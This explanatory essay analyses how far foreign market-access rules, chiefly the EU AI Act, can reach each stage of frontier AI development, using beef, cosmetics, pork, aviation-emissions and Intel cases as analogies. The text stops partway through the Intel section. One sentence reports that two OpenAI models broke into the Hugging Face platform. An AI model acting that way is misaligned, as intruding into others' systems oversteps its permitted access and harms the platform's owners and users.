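# Which stages of frontier AI development foreign market-access rules can reach

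## The development pipeline and the power to refuse a market

A market-access rule is a condition that a seller must meet to sell in a territory. Governments set such conditions for products such as meat, medicines and cars, and enforce them with fines or exclusion from the market. In the 2020s, some governments began to set them for general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. The few companies that train the most capable of these models are called frontier developers, and nearly all of them have their headquarters in the United States or China. A government elsewhere usually has no frontier laboratory at home to inspect, so its main way to influence how these companies work is to set conditions on their access to customers in its territory.

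The European Union has gone furthest in using the power to refuse market access, with its AI Act of 2024. As the legal scholars Almada and Radu (2024) point out in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, companies outside the Union lead most AI development, so the Act's influence abroad rests largely on the incentive to sell in the European market. The strength of that incentive depends on what a rule requires. A rule on what a chatbot may show a customer in Paris requires something quite different from a rule on how a company in San Francisco runs its experiments, even if the fine is the same.

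### Five stages of a model's life

Pretraining is the first and largest training run. The developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that data well. The model's general abilities come from this run. The developer's staff can observe the run, and the data centre's operator can see how many chips it uses and for how long. Nothing is released at this stage. Two kinds of problem can start here. The developer may have gathered the data unlawfully, for instance by copying protected works, or the model may pick up abilities that nobody intended, such as skill at breaking into computers.

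Fine-tuning is a smaller round of training after pretraining that shapes the model's behavior, including its tone, what it refuses, and how it uses tools. The people who write and grade sample answers, often contractors, see parts of the process, but the developer has still released nothing. If fine-tuning goes wrong, the model behaves badly, for example by flattering its users or giving instructions for a weapon. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, so a developer can make several versions from one pretrained model, including a version for a single country.

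In internal deployment, the developer uses the model only inside the company, for instance to write software or run experiments for the next model. A model with an internet connection can still act on other people's computers, even if it has never been sold. A flaw in the model can also pass into the successor it helps to build, and a company can have a powerful capability for months without anyone outside knowing.

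With a release through an application programming interface (API), customers send requests to the model over the internet and receive its answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A chatbot app works much the same way from the developer's side. Anyone with an account, including a journalist or an official, can examine the answers. Most problems are misuse or plain error. The developer keeps control throughout and can log requests, block an account, filter answers for one country or switch the model off.

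Some developers go further and publish their models' weights. Anyone can then copy, run and alter these open-weight models. Outsiders can study them, though often not their training data. Publishing the weights also releases any dangerous abilities the models have. Users can train away the refusals, and an order to the developer cannot recover copies that others have already downloaded.

The stages overlap, since staff often use a model while colleagues are still fine-tuning it, and many models never reach the last stage. A foreign regulator's authority usually begins with a sale, and the developer has sold nothing in the first three stages.

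### What a regulator abroad has to work with

A product rule sets conditions on what a product is like or does. A recent example is the AI Act's ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, lets developers build the technical capability but bans them from supplying the system. The ban covers systems made for the purpose, and also general systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer has not put reasonable safeguards in place. The preamble lists safeguards that could count. Some, such as cleaning the data and training the model to refuse, take place during development. Others include abuse detection and filters on requests, and a developer can add the filters shortly before release. Developers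 can largely choose among these safeguards as long as the result is reliable, so a product rule may affect training but often need not.

A process rule is a condition on how the maker produced a product, wherever that happened. *Article 53* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, contains two clear examples. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Two models could give identical answers even if only one complied, so a regulator needs information from inside the company to enforce a process rule.

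Demands for information are therefore a tool in their own right. Article 53 also requires developers to record how they trained and tested a model, along with the results of its evaluation, and to give these records to the regulator on request. The records let officials learn about work done in a distant laboratory, but their weakness is that the developer writes them.

Regulators can enforce these rules through fines and exclusion from the market. Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission, which is the EU's executive, can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, the maximum fine rises with sales in countries where the EU has no authority. However, a company with no office, assets or customers in the EU may not pay. Exclusion doesn't depend on collecting money,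 and *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

### The AI Act's scheme and dates

The Act is product-safety law. Almada and Radu trace that choice to the limits of the EU's powers, because the Union has a general competence to harmonise rules for its internal market but none to legislate for fundamental rights. Under product-safety law, the maker shows that a product meets certain requirements before it enters the market and monitors it afterwards. The Act bans some uses of AI systems, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring or exam scoring, and imposes no special duties on others. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. All their developers, which the Act calls "providers", have the duties on records, copyright and training summaries, with some relief for open models. Providers of models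 in the top tier, general-purpose models with systemic risk, have further duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Developers in that tier must test their models and reduce the risks they find. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the areas concerned as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. Article 55, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, extends the duty to risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, though it is disputed whether this covers a model the developer never sells. These duties apply to a developer outside Europe once it places the model on the Union market, meaning that it supplies the model there for the first time in the course of business. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces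 the duties. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025.

The duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Models on sale before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. In the year before the powers began, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. As that year ended, the European Commission said these dialogues were still the Office's "first tool of choice" and that it would use the formal powers where dialogue was not enough. A developer must also tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the top tier, which can be well before any sale.

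The EU amended the Act in July 2026, days before the enforcement powers began. The amendment delayed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, but it kept the dates for the rules on general-purpose models. It changed only one paragraph of the chapter on those models, on how the Commission assesses codes of practice, and left the fines in Article 101 unchanged. It also added powers of on-site inspection, but only for AI systems, including a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. Officials may enter only business premises "located in the Union", so they may not enter a laboratory in California.

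### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes follow EU rules even in countries that don't require it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect and set out five conditions for it. The market must be large enough that leaving it would hurt companies. The regulator must be able to write workable rules and enforce them. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The buyers must be unable to move to a laxer jurisdiction. An investment fund can move, but a hospital in Lyon that wants an AI model can't. The fifth condition is non-divisibility, meaning that it must be expensive for a firm to comply in one market only and carry on as before elsewhere. Otherwise, firms will follow the rule only where they have to.

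The EU plainly meets the condition on size for frontier AI, but its capacity is more doubtful. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. The July amendment requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no particular sum.

Divisibility varies by development stage. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) use the term "early forking" for changing something fundamental early in development and then maintaining two versions side by side, which makes splitting a product expensive. Filtering answers to European users requires no fork. A second fine-tuned version is a late and fairly cheap fork, while a second pretraining run that leaves out disputed data is about as early and expensive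 as forks get.

Their report was a forecast based on a draft of the Act, written in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They judged it likely that parts of the Act would change products outside Europe and that other governments would copy parts of it. They thought changes to products were most likely at large American technology companies with high-risk systems, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional. They expected requirements on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity to spread readily beyond Europe.

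The forecast is hard to assess so far because the high-risk duties at its centre will not apply before December 2027, so any effect to date comes from companies preparing early. The forecast is least definite about what it called foundation models, roughly today's general-purpose models, although this part bears most directly on frontier developers. The draft did not class these models as high-risk, and the forecast suggested only that developers might want products built on them to meet EU requirements by default.

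Almada and Radu also expect the Act to spread, but they worry about what that would mean for fundamental rights. Product-safety law treats risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its severity. Some harms to rights don't fit that formula, particularly those that build up from many small practices, and countries that copy the Act would copy the gap. Product-safety law also takes effect when a product arrives on a market, and this limitation matters more for a developer's early work.

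### Three tests

A foreign rule usually has to pass three tests to change what happens at a given stage of development.

A market-access rule applies to an activity only if the activity falls within the rule's terms and the rule attaches to something the regulator has authority over, normally a sale or an effect in its territory. A rule on the content of API answers easily meets both conditions, but a rule on experiments with a model that nobody outside the company can buy may not.

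Regulators can try out a chatbot themselves, but they learn about most earlier development work only from the developer, from a whistleblower or by chance. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (Gao 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

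A developer can comply with a rule, stay in the market without complying and risk the penalty, or leave. It will tend to choose the cheapest option, so whether the sanction changes its decision depends on what each option costs, and those costs can differ enormously between rules.

### An invented example

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $50 billion a year, of which $10 billion comes from a foreign market at a profit margin of 40%. Leaving that market would cost the company $4 billion a year in profit, while a fine at the AI Act's ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover would cost $1.5 billion.

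The regulator now demands a filter that blocks certain answers to users in its territory. The filter costs $50 million to build and run, which is a thirtieth of the maximum fine and an eightieth of a year's lost profit, so the developer complies. It would comply even if it thought the regulator unlikely to act, because the filter is cheaper than the expected fine whenever the chance of the full fine is more than one in thirty.

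Next the regulator demands that the developer wait some months before using a new model in its own research, so that outside experts can test it first. The developer expects rivals to overtake it in those months and estimates that the delay would cost it $10 billion. The maximum fine and a year's exclusion from the market would together cost $5.5 billion, so the developer refuses, although the threat is the same as it was for the previous demand.

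Much of the difference arises because the developer can limit the filter to the foreign market but has one research programme for the whole world. The filter's cost is therefore in proportion to the revenue the regulator can take away. A delay to research puts all $50 billion of revenue at risk, of which the regulator controls a fifth. For a year's exclusion to match the cost of the delay, the foreign market would have to supply half of the company's revenue.

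Breaches of the second demand, the research delay, are also harder to detect because they happen inside the company, whereas any user can check whether a filter works. If the developer sees a one-in-ten chance of being caught and fined in full, the expected fine falls to $150 million.

The $4 billion is a rough figure. It may be too low, because the company would have to pay to train its models even without the foreign market, so a margin that deducts part of that cost understates what the company would lose by leaving. It may also be too high, because Article 93 applies to individual models, so a developer that withdraws one can keep selling the others.

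The length of the exclusion matters more than either correction. The delay is a one-time loss, while exclusion costs the developer $4 billion in profit every year. Lost profit passes $10 billion after two and a half years, so waiting is the better choice only if the developer expects to be excluded for longer than that. Customers in the territory spend $10 billion a year on its models, and the regulator would have to keep those models from its own companies and households for the whole period.

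## Rules on how a product was made: beef, cosmetics and pork

Since 1989 the European Union has refused beef from cattle given growth hormones, including American beef. Keeping the ban was fairly easy because European households could buy other beef. The ban is a process rule, and producers' responses to two other process rules are well documented. One is an EU ban on selling cosmetics tested on animals, and the other is a California law on pork from tightly confined pigs. Most of the production that these regulators objected to took place outside their territory.

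### Hormone-free cattle for Europe

American cattle feeders commonly put a small hormone implant under the skin of an animal's ear to make it gain weight faster. The EU bans six hormones for this purpose, both in its own herds and in animals whose meat it imports. Three of the six occur naturally in cattle, so a test on a steak can't always show whether the animal had an implant, and officials have to trace the animal's history to find out.

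The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreement on food safety lets a government go beyond international standards only if it has assessed the risk. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest tribunal, ruled against the EU. The EU had studies showing that the hormones could cause cancer, but the studies did not address the residues people would eat in meat. The EU kept the ban. In July 1999 the United States put 100% tariffs on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, the amount WTO arbitrators had allowed, and the dispute continued for another decade.

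Meanwhile, some ranchers set up a separate supply for Europe. The first American programme for hormone-free exports began in 1989 but stopped in July 1999 because of concerns about its controls, according to Natural Products Insider's *USDA Develops Third-Party Certification Standards for EU Non-Hormone Treated Cattle Program* (1999). That September, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) wrote standards for independent certifiers, and the programme restarted under them.

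The programme certifies cattle from birth. Cattle not verified before leaving their first farm can never qualify, according to USDA's *QAD Questions and Answers*. The requirements in USDA (2006) apply to everyone who keeps the animals, including the stockers who graze young cattle and the feedlots that fatten them. Each delivery to the slaughterhouse carries papers stating that the cattle meet the EU's requirements, and the slaughterhouse keeps these animals and their meat apart from the rest. Laboratories also analyse tissue samples, according to USMEF's *Non hormone-treated cattle programme*, a guide from the American meat exporters' federation. Under USDA's *EU NHTC Program Requirements* (2021), each slaughterhouse needs EU approval and a written control programme, and an accredited outside auditor checks the documented system.

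None of this applies to cattle that will never go to Europe, and American feedlots still routinely use implants. A 2009 agreement made it more attractive to raise cattle separately for Europe by letting hormone-free American beef into the EU without duty. Shipments to Europe then rose by 300%, according to The Beef Site's *US Reissued With Zero Duty Agreement*, though Europe has remained a minor customer. The ban gave ranchers a reason to change their practices only for cattle they wanted to sell there.

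The EU also depended on help from the exporters' own government. American inspectors and auditors do the daily checking because American exporters want the sales. If a foreign government were unwilling to help, a regulator would need another way to see what happens on the farm.

### Animal tests done for another country's law

The EU's Cosmetics Regulation restricts how companies obtain evidence about their ingredients. Since 2013 it has barred them from selling a cosmetic in the Union if its ingredients were tested on animals "in order to meet the requirements of this Regulation". But China and some other countries required animal tests for certain products. A company selling in both the EU and China needed to know whether an animal test done for the Chinese authorities would bar an ingredient from cosmetics sold in the EU.

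Three members of the European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients, a trade association, had tested ingredients on animals outside the EU so that they could sell in China and Japan. CosmeticOBS reported that they kept the ingredients out of European products because they risked criminal penalties in the United Kingdom, then an EU member. The federation argued that the ban covered only tests run to satisfy EU law, not tests run for foreign authorities. The High Court in London referred the question to the EU's highest court.

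The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 21 September 2016 in *European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients* (case C-592/14). According to its press release on the judgment, *EU law protects the EU market from cosmetic products* (2016), the Union may block the sale of a cosmetic if the company uses results from animal tests done outside the EU to prove that the product is safe.

The court's reasoning starts from the regulation's requirement for a report showing that the product is safe. Once a company puts a test's results into that report, the test helps to meet an EU requirement, wherever and for whatever reason the company ran it. If the location mattered, companies could get around the ban by testing in other countries, as EUbusiness summarised the court's concern. If the results stay out of the report, the test helps to meet only the foreign law, so the EU ban doesn't apply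 to it.

The federation's reading would have let a company run every animal test abroad, cite Chinese law as the reason, and then use the data in Europe. If testing alone had triggered the ban, a company that obeyed Chinese law would have lost the European market for that ingredient. The court instead applied the ban when a company relies on the test data, which is something the company does in order to sell in the EU.

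Suppose a company tests a face-cream ingredient on rabbits' eyes for the Chinese authorities. It can still sell the cream in the EU if its European safety report rests on cell-culture tests and older published data. If the rabbit test is its only evidence that the ingredient won't damage eyes, it must find other evidence or stay out of the EU. Citeline's *Landmark EU Ruling* concluded that companies would not necessarily have to choose between the EU and China, although their safety reports might be harder to compile.

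Officials can check compliance without visiting the laboratory. Article 11 of the regulation requires a product information file, kept at an address in the Union, which must include data on animal tests done for foreign authorities. An inspector can learn from the file that a test took place in Shanghai and see whether the safety report relies on it, but has to trust that the file is complete. A company that knows from the rabbit test that its ingredient is harmless can also choose its other tests with more confidence, and the safety report need not mention this.

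### Proposition 12 and the pig barn

California voters approved Proposition 12 in 2018 with 63% of the vote (Tidgren, *California's Proposition 12 Survives Supreme Court Challenge*). The law bans the sale in California of whole cuts of pork from breeding pigs that were too confined to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, or from those pigs' immediate offspring. Each sow must have at least 24 square feet (2.2 square metres). Many American farms keep pregnant sows in gestation stalls, metal enclosures too narrow for the animal to turn around in. Californians eat about 13% of the pork eaten in the United States, but the state raises less than 0.1% of the country's hogs, Cook told Congress on behalf of the National Pork Producers Council, the industry's main lobby group (Cook 2025, *An Examination of the Implications of Proposition 12*). Nearly all the farms that would have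 to change were in other states.

The council sued. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states, and judges have inferred from this a limit on what states may do, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The producers argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. They also argued that the burden on interstate trade far outweighed any benefit to Californians. They said farmers would have to convert even if little or none of their pork went to California, because the meat of one pig ends up in many states.

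In May 2023, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The majority found that the older cases had struck down laws favouring local businesses, whereas Proposition 12 treats Californian and out-of-state farmers alike. The justices refused to adopt a blanket rule against even-handed state laws that affect people elsewhere (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law*, 2023).

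Four of the five justices in the majority thought the producers had not plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and three of the five thought judges had no way to weigh money against a moral objection to cruelty. Chief Justice Roberts disagreed with the outcome. According to the Federalist Society's summary of his opinion, he thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden and would have sent the case back. The ruling concerns American constitutional law and doesn't bind the EU or other foreign regulators, but it shows that a sale can be a sufficient legal basis for a rule about barns more than a thousand miles away.

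CDFA's *Regulatory Framework* describes how the state's agriculture department checks compliance. Sow farms and pork distributors need a certificate, which they renew each year after an on-site inspection, usually by a private certifier accredited by the department. Farms that only fatten the piglets need no certificate, because the law sets no space requirement for them. Records must link the meat to certified farms, and officials at 16 border stations check shipping documents on lorries entering the state. The California Code of Regulations requires certified farmers to admit the certifier and state officials to every enclosure. California has no power to inspect a barn in Iowa without the farmer's consent, so it made that consent a condition of sale. Drug regulators gain access to foreign factories in much the same way.

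### How much of the pork industry changed

Pork prices in California rose and stayed up. Lwin, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Updated Evidence on the Impact of Proposition 12 on Pork Prices*, compared supermarket prices in California with those in the rest of the country, leaving out Massachusetts, which has a similar law. From the 18 months before the law took effect to the two years after full enforcement began in January 2024, the price gap widened by 72.7 cents a pound. Loins went from 2% cheaper in California to about 30% more expensive. The gap for sausage, which the law exempts, did not change, so a general rise in Californian food prices is an unlikely explanation. California's share of national pork purchases fell from 8.5% to 7.1%.

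Shoppers in California and Massachusetts paid about $403 million more over the 25 months. Lwin and colleagues estimate that farmers received 30% of this and that more than half was added between the packing plant and the checkout.

Most of the country's pork production stayed outside the rule. Compliant pork averaged 5.3% of wholesale volume after enforcement began, up from 3.4% before, and peaked at 7.2%. These figures understate the number of pigs involved because they count only meat sold under the compliant label. Packers used the label for nearly all the spareribs from compliant pigs but sold much of the ham without it. Even so, the producers' warning that farms would have to convert regardless of where they sold their pork has not come true.

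More producers have invested in compliance than the volume suggests. About 27% had invested or were investing to comply by 2025, according to a USDA letter described in Roll Call's *Republicans ready assault on California animal welfare law* (2025). The two figures are compatible because some of these producers were still building and others may have converted only part of their farms. California's certificates record whether a farm is a "split operation", under the California Code of Regulations' *Granting Certification*.

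The premium for compliant pigs explains much of this. Cook cites a study in which a new barn for 4,800 sows would need a premium of $4.67 to $7.93 per piglet to break even, and $14.93 to $19.58 per piglet for 15 years to do as well as a barn with gestation stalls. In mid-2025 buyers were paying an average of $8.71 a head. That was enough for some farmers, particularly those whose barns needed little work, but far too little to make stalls a bad investment for everyone else.

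Estimates of the cost per sow vary widely. The USDA letter put it at $3,500 to $4,500, while *Are Welfare Laws Reshaping U.S. Animal Product Production And Trade?*, by the animal advocacy research group Faunalytics, cites producer reports of around $700. Much of the difference may come from what each figure covers. Cook gives $4,000 to $4,500 for a new barn and as little as $100 to $200 for a farm that already keeps sows in groups and only reduces their number.

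Faunalytics also looked for evidence that producers had diverted pork abroad. Countries without strict welfare rules, especially Mexico, took 40.9% of American pork exports in 2018 and 50.9% in 2024. The trade statistics don't separate compliant from non-compliant pork, and a swine fever epidemic in China distorted the market in those years, so the diversion is plausible but unproven.

The industry has also asked Congress to overturn the law. The House of Representatives included the Save Our Bacon Act, which would have overridden Proposition 12 and similar state laws, in its version of the 2026 farm bill. The Senate draft left it out, and the committee's Republican chairman said he favoured the override but had found no Democrat to support it, according to RFD-TV's *Boozman Explains Why Prop 12 Was Left Out*. On 6 December 2026 the leaders of both agriculture committees released a joint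 text without the override, according to SEJ's *Congress Forges Compromise To Get Farm Bill Near Finish Line* (2026), but Congress had yet to pass it. The campaign group Humane World Action Fund counts this as the fifth failed attempt since 2008 (*Major victory for farmed animals*, 2026).

Some of the opposition came from hog farmers. Those who have converted earn their premium only while the law stands. One Pennsylvania farmer told Spotlight PA (2026) that the issue had started a "civil war" in the industry. A rule on how a product is made can therefore gain supporters among the producers it regulates.

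### What trade law allows

Congress could override California's law by statute, but not an EU law. A government whose exporters face an EU law has to rely on tariffs, negotiation or a complaint to the WTO.

WTO members promise not to ban one another's goods and not to treat them worse than similar domestic goods. Shrimp are similar goods however they were caught, so a rule on how a product was made can easily break these promises. Two dispute panels in the early 1990s ruled against an American ban on tuna from fleets that killed too many dolphins, though the countries then party to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) never formally adopted the reports. Governments can still defend such a rule under Article XX of the GATT, which lists exceptions for aims such as conserving natural resources and protecting public morals. The same article forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination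 in how a government applies the rule.

The leading case is *Shrimp-Turtle*. The United States refused shrimp from countries that did not require their trawlers to use devices that let sea turtles escape from the nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that a government may, in principle, make market access depend on how producers abroad work, and it noted that the turtles also swim in American waters. The United States lost because of how it ran the scheme. It required every country to adopt essentially the American programme, negotiated seriously with only some of them, and refused shrimp even from boats that used the devices if their government lacked a certificate. The United States then agreed to accept comparable programmes, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme. The objection about the boats gives governments a reason to judge goods individually rather than by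 their country of origin.

In *Seal Products* (2014) the Appellate Body accepted that public moral concern about seal hunting could justify an EU ban on the products. The EU lost on an exception for Indigenous hunts, because in practice the exception helped Greenland far more than Canada. The EU then rewrote the exception and kept the ban. The Appellate Body left open whether a government may use Article XX to protect its public's morals from conduct that takes place entirely abroad.

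These rulings give a foreign regulator considerable freedom if it treats exporters evenly. They are also hard to enforce. Companies can't bring a case, the EU accepted American tariffs rather than admit hormone-treated beef, and the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019 for lack of members. The two rulings concern goods, but access to an AI model over the internet is probably a service, which a separate WTO agreement covers. That agreement's exceptions include public morals but not natural resources.

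### Where a producer can split production, and where it can't

Producers responded to all three rules by separating the part of their work that served the regulated market. Ranchers separated animals, cosmetics companies separated evidence, and pork producers separated barns. Separation usually costs less than changing everything. USDA economists put the cost of keeping compliant pork separate at 7 to 11 cents a pound, according to Roll Call. If the whole American herd had to adjust, consumers would lose about $41 billion over 15 years, in one scenario that Cook cites.

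The exception is the individual pig, which can't be raised partly to one standard and partly to another. Proposition 12 covers cuts that make up 53% to 56% of the carcass, by Cook's estimate, but the sow must be housed to California's standard even if the ham goes to Ohio and the trimmings go into sausage. Buyers in other states therefore receive meat from compliant pigs even though their own laws don't require it. A process rule changes production for other markets when a single act of production supplies several markets at once.

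For a frontier developer, fine-tuning a separate version for Europe is like converting one barn. Pretraining is more like raising the pig, because one run usually serves every market. If the developer complied with a rule on that run, customers everywhere would be affected, but the developer might instead keep the model out of the regulated market. All three rules worked through products that companies wanted to sell, and a model used only for the developer's own research is not for sale.

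## Rules on conduct abroad: airline emissions, Intel and Clearview AI

Pork must enter California to be sold there, so the state could regulate the product itself. European authorities have also claimed power over activities that bring no product into Europe: fuel burned over the Atlantic, a chip deal between an American and a Chinese company, and the collection of photographs by Clearview AI, a New York firm. Courts have largely accepted these claims, but airlines never had to pay for most of the disputed flights, and Clearview appears to have paid nothing.

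### A charge on the whole flight

Under the EU's Emissions Trading System, power stations and factories must hand over an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. They buy some allowances and receive others free, and the EU issues fewer over time, so emitting becomes more expensive. A 2008 directive extended the system to airlines from 1 January 2012. It covered every flight that took off from or landed at an EU airport, and airlines owed allowances for the entire journey. An airline flying from San Francisco to London would need allowances for emissions over Montana, Canada and the Atlantic.

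American Airlines, Continental, United and their trade association sued in London, and the High Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The airlines relied on customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, under which every state is sovereign over its own airspace, no state may claim the high seas, and aircraft may fly over them freely. In *Air Transport Association of America and Others* (2011), the Court accepted that these principles bound the EU. But it would look only for manifest errors in how EU lawmakers had applied them, which made the airlines' task harder.

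The court first reasoned that a plane at a European airport is physically in EU territory and therefore subject to the EU's "unlimited jurisdiction". The scheme did not apply to planes that only crossed the ocean, or to planes that crossed a member state without landing. An airline owed allowances only because it had chosen to run a commercial route to or from an EU airport.

The court also had to explain why the airline should pay for the whole journey. It answered that the EU may allow a business activity in its territory on condition that the operator meets the EU's environmental criteria, especially where these follow from an international agreement such as the UN climate convention. It added that EU law applies in full within EU territory even when pollution affecting that territory comes partly from events elsewhere. The airlines also invoked an air transport treaty between the EU and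 the United States, but the treaty requires each side's airlines to obey the other's laws on entry and departure. The court held that the scheme was such a law, and it applied to European and American airlines alike.

The court thus treated the landing in London as the regulated event, and emissions over Canada as a way of measuring the charge. The airlines had reason to find this artificial, since a charge on fuel burned over Canada gives an airline the same incentive to burn less there as a Canadian tax would. But the reasoning has a limit, because an airline owes nothing for a flight from Singapore to Sydney, however much it earns in Europe.

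The court has since used similar reasoning to protect passengers. In 2022 it applied the EU's compensation rules to travellers from Brussels to San José, California, who were delayed on the American leg, because their journey had started in the EU.

### How retaliation shrank the scheme

The airlines lost their case in December 2011, and within a year the EU had stopped enforcing the scheme on flights to and from other continents. The think tank American Action Forum, in *U.S.-EU Aviation Carbon-price Battle Ahead?* (2026), attributes this to a backlash from large economies, including the United States, China and India. China threatened to cancel orders for Airbus aircraft. The US Congress passed a law letting the transport secretary forbid American airlines to take part in the scheme if the secretary finds this in the public interest.

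The EU seems to have given way more to the prospect of that law than to the law itself. The Commission announced the pause in mid-November 2012, about two weeks before President Obama signed the act, and no secretary has used the power.

The scheme itself met the three tests fairly easily. The court had confirmed that the law applied, and officials could check an airline's reported fuel use against its routes and aircraft. An airline that ignored the scheme faced a penalty of €100 for each missing allowance and eventually a ban on operating in Europe. An allowance cost less than €10 for most of 2012, so any airline deciding for itself would have bought allowances.

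The American law targeted that decision. If the secretary had used it, an airline could have obeyed the EU only by breaking the law at home. Otherwise it would have had to incur European penalties or stop flying there. A foreign regulator can usually overcome a company's own reluctance to comply, but overcoming a ban from the company's government is much harder.

Retaliation doesn't always work, since the EU kept its hormone ban despite American tariffs. But those tariffs affected little trade, whereas one large order for long-haul jets can be worth billions of dollars. Several governments also objected to the airline scheme at the same time. And the EU could present its retreat as waiting for the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which was working on a global scheme. In 2016 ICAO agreed on one, called CORSIA, under which airlines buy credits to offset emissions above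 a baseline. The EU had planned to pause for a year, but it kept extending the pause.

### The 2026 review

The EU scheme now covers flights within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and flights from there to Switzerland and the United Kingdom. EU law required the Commission to review this limit by July 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that the scheme would probably widen to all flights leaving the area from January 2027 if CORSIA did not match the goals of the Paris climate agreement or covered less than 70% of global aviation emissions. Aviation Benefits Beyond Borders, a campaign group, puts CORSIA's coverage at about 60% of emissions from international flights.

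The Commission found CORSIA too weak, but it did not propose to cover all departing flights. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), published on 17 July, the scheme would extend to flights that leave the EEA for airports within 5,000 kilometres of its centre, measured from Frankfurt airport. The change would start in 2029, and the present limit would stay for 2027 and 2028 (Clyde & Co, *EU-ETS*, 2026). Airlines could deduct what they pay under CORSIA. All business jet flights to or from the EEA would also require allowances, whatever the distance.

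The circle includes Istanbul, Dubai and Doha but excludes the United States and China. *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East* (Lecca, 2026) reports that a senior EU official had described covering all departing flights as "one of the options", and that the Commission chose the smaller area after that option met opposition. The campaign group T&E says in *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport* that excluding American and Chinese airports reduces the risk of retaliation. It accepts the proposal as a first step but wants every departing flight covered from 2028.

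The boundary produces some odd results. In an example from the American Action Forum, a passenger flying from Frankfurt to San Francisco through Istanbul would take one leg inside the scheme, while a passenger on the direct flight would take none. Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe* notes that the proposal also leaves out flights arriving from most other countries. In 2011 the court had approved a charge on both arriving and departing flights.

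ICAO criticised the proposal on the day it appeared because it would duplicate CORSIA, the global scheme. Countries inside the circle have also objected. At an ICAO conference in Montreal in November, Saudi Arabia, backed by Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt, argued that CORSIA should remain the only such measure for international flights (Corry 2026, *Middle Eastern states oppose EU aviation emissions plan*). Gulf airlines are among Airbus's largest customers, so the smaller circle does not remove the risk of retaliation. The European Parliament and the member governments still have to approve the change.

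The Commission plans to assess CORSIA again in 2032. If it finds the global scheme effective, it would shrink the EU scheme back to roughly its present area. If not, it may propose to cover all departing flights. The American Action Forum expects the transport secretary to invoke the 2011 act if that happens, and estimates the cost to American airlines at €9 billion a year or more. That looks too high, because the calculation covers all direct flights between the EU and the United States, many of which European airlines operate. The cost per passenger is modest. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, modelled a price of €70 a tonne on all departing flights. On the North American routes where passengers could most easily avoid the charge by changing planes elsewhere, it would add an average of €21.40, or 6.4% of the fare. As in 2012, the dispute between governments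 would mostly be about who may set the charge.

### Intel's deals in China

European competition officials have regulated conduct abroad for decades with far less retaliation. Intel, the American chip maker, gave computer makers rebates on condition that they bought all or almost all of their main processors from Intel. It also paid some of them to delay, cancel or restrict products containing chips from its rival AMD. The Commission called these payments "naked restrictions" and in 2009 fined Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its dominant position.

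One of the computer makers was Lenovo, a Chinese company. Its 2006 and 2007 agreements with Intel covered chips that Intel made and sold outside Europe, for computers that Lenovo built in China, according to Inside Global Tech's *The European Court of Justice's Judgment in Intel* (2017). Intel argued that the Commission had no authority over these deals because EU competition law covered a foreign company's conduct only if the company put it into practice in Europe, for example by selling there.

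The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2017), rejected that argument. It accepted a second basis for jurisdiction, the "qualified effects" test, under which EU competition law applies if conduct abroad will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. A lower EU court had already used the test in *Gencor*, but this was the first time the Court of Justice endorsed it, according to Competition Bulletin (2017). The judges reasoned that companies could otherwise escape the law by making their agreements outside the EU.

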